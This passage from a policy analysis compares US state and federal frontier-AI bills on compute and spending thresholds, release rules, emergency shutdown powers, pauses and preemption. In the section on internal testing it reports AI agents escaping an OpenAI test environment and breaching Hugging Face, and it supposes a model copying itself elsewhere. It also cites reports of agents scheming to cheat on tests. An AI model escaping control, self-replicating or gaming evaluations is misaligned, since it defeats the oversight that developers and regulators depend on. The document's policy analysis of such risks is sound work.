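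Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A developer that gives its models away may spend billions on training and earn very little. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also considers spending. Its July 2026 version defines a large developer as one that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

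Suppose two companies have each trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The first earns $300 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, while the second earns $600 million and has spent $400 million. The state laws place the heavier duties on the second company, and the July bill places them on the first. The bill's spending test seems better for judging danger, because a company that spends more on development is more likely to build something new and powerful.

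The computing threshold may exempt more models than its drafters expected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained one larger model, but duties that apply to each frontier model might not cover its smaller models. The July bill would let officials raise its thresholds by rule, but its summary does not mention a power to lower them, which officials are more likely to need as training becomes more efficient.

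### An open-weight model with a dangerous biological capability

The state laws would not prevent a company from publishing a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus. A large developer would have to explain its risk assessment and follow its own framework. A small developer might only have to publish a report on the model, and a developer that stayed under 10²⁶ operations would have no duty under these laws.

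A release rule deals with this danger best, because the government can act while the developer still has the only copy. But the rule has to require testing the model without its safeguards, and it cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights on a foreign site.

A ban on superintelligence would not cover a model that excels at virology and is mediocre at everything else. The Sanders bill covers such a model only because it also lists help with biological weapons as a precursor trait. A pause would prevent the development of more capable models, but a developer could still publish a model it had trained before the pause began.

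Governments could also make misuse harder by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who is buying them. Such a law would work against users of both open and closed models, including models published years ago. It would miss people who make their own DNA or get it from suppliers the law doesn't cover, so it would supplement a release rule rather than replace it.

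### The three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

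| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Status | Revised bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |

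The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and officials would need new findings to renew it. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, so a company that defied a 90-day order could owe $900 million for a single violation. A penalty of that size is far more likely to influence a large developer than the state fines are.

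The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

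The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders available almost at once, but most of its other provisions would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those provisions would take effect in January 2029. All three sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress in January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

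### A model that escapes during internal testing

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of this case, and most of the rules above would not have stopped it. A release rule would have applied too late, because the agents left a test environment inside OpenAI. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment, but a test can itself be dangerous if the model can reach the internet. A law would also have to set rules for the test, such as disconnecting the computers from outside networks and having someone monitor the agents.

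SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the breach. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI would still have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July version of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement and counts any loss of control, which could warn a regulator before a much worse incident.

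A bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such powers depend on someone noticing the problem, and no official could have ordered a halt in the nearly two weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach. The order would also work only while the model was running on computers the company controlled. If the model had copied itself elsewhere, the government would have to find the copies first.

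The main American computer crime law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a company whose AI agents broke in without anyone's knowledge. Under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, the victim would not have to prove that anyone at the developer intended the attack.

### The case that targeted rules come too late

Rules on the use or release of a model apply only once it has outside users or has been released. Before then, a developer may use its most capable model internally for months, perhaps to write code for its successor. If such a model escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, regulators would have no chance to learn from it and prevent another.

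Penalties do not solve this problem, because a company can lose no more than it owns. The threat of a fine or a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost far more than that. Tests may also fail to reveal the danger. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the lead sponsors of the three state laws cite recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests.

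The sponsors of the strongest state AI laws conclude that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They want the laboratories to negotiate a framework immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. They say this would not replace legislation. Still, they do not expect their own laws to be enough, which is striking because their careers give them good reason to praise what they passed.

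This argument works against rules that cover only use or release, but a targeted rule can also apply during development. Examples are the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities and the rule Narayanan favours against closed loops of AI research. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. By banning only one method of development, a rule of this kind could prevent some of the same disasters as a ban on superintelligence and leave most AI research legal, but only if its drafters have correctly identified the dangerous method.

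### The case that nobody could enforce a ban

Opponents of a ban can object to how it is defined, because a developer may not know until after training whether a model violates it. A limit on the computing used for training avoids that problem but could become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. A fixed limit would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent, and repeatedly lowering it would eventually restrict ordinary research.

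Verification is difficult because the same chips can train models and serve customers. Reinforcement learning, which is part of modern training, makes the two uses even harder to tell apart. The model produces large numbers of answers, and the developer's software adjusts it to make answers like the good ones more likely. Much of this would look like a busy chatbot service to an inspector who sees only the chips' activity.

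A permanent ban also has to work every year in every country. If the chance that someone secretly builds superintelligence were 2% a year, the chance of it happening at least once would be about 6% over three years and 64% over fifty. The real annual risk is unknown and would probably rise as computing became cheaper, raising the long-run figure.

This is a strong argument against relying on a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a pause of a few years. Very few companies can train frontier models today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and a government could place inspectors in all of them. A temporary pause would still be useful because each year would give researchers more time to work on control.

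Supporters of licensing face some of the same difficulties. A regulator that licenses large training runs has to find unlicensed ones, which are as easy to hide as banned ones. Anyone who thinks a ban is impossible to verify should therefore explain how they would verify compliance with licensing, especially in China. The regulator also has to define what is safe enough. The test in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could disagree completely about that.

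### Rules that fit together and rules that compete

Many of these rules can coexist. Utility regulators set electricity rates, and attorneys general sue companies that mislead parents. Both kinds of work are compatible with a ban on superintelligence and would still be needed under one. A pause can also come before licensing, as in the Sanders bill.

Different rules for frontier models would draw on the same limited supply of experts. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new ones. The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI power over the pace of development, and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would assign it monitoring work as well, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A ban would require people with the same skills to judge whether a system was prohibited. If CAISI had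 40 qualified evaluators and put six in each of five companies, it would have ten left for open-weight models, smaller developers and everything else.

Private testing organisations could add capacity, and both the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on them. But they would hire from the same small group of specialists, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act the largest developers would choose their own testers. The institute thinks the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are so few developers to test. That seems the better choice if Congress pays for it. Without the money, officials would either approve models they had barely examined or delay every release, creating an unplanned pause.

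State law has been the main bargaining chip. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have let Washington block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, contained a similar trade. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

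Someone who mainly fears loss of control might accept this trade, because a national power to stop a dangerous model could matter more than any state law. A parent whose state has strict chatbot rules would have good reason to refuse it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act reduced this conflict by overriding new state duties on catastrophic risk while preserving laws that protect minors. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws.

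Groups with different priorities have also rejected the trade together. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute all signed a September letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding government standards, independent tests before both internal and external deployment, and the preservation of state laws. They mentioned further safety requirements for children's chatbots only among other measures that deserve attention. Children's advocates therefore supported rules on frontier risk without making their own main concern a condition of their support.
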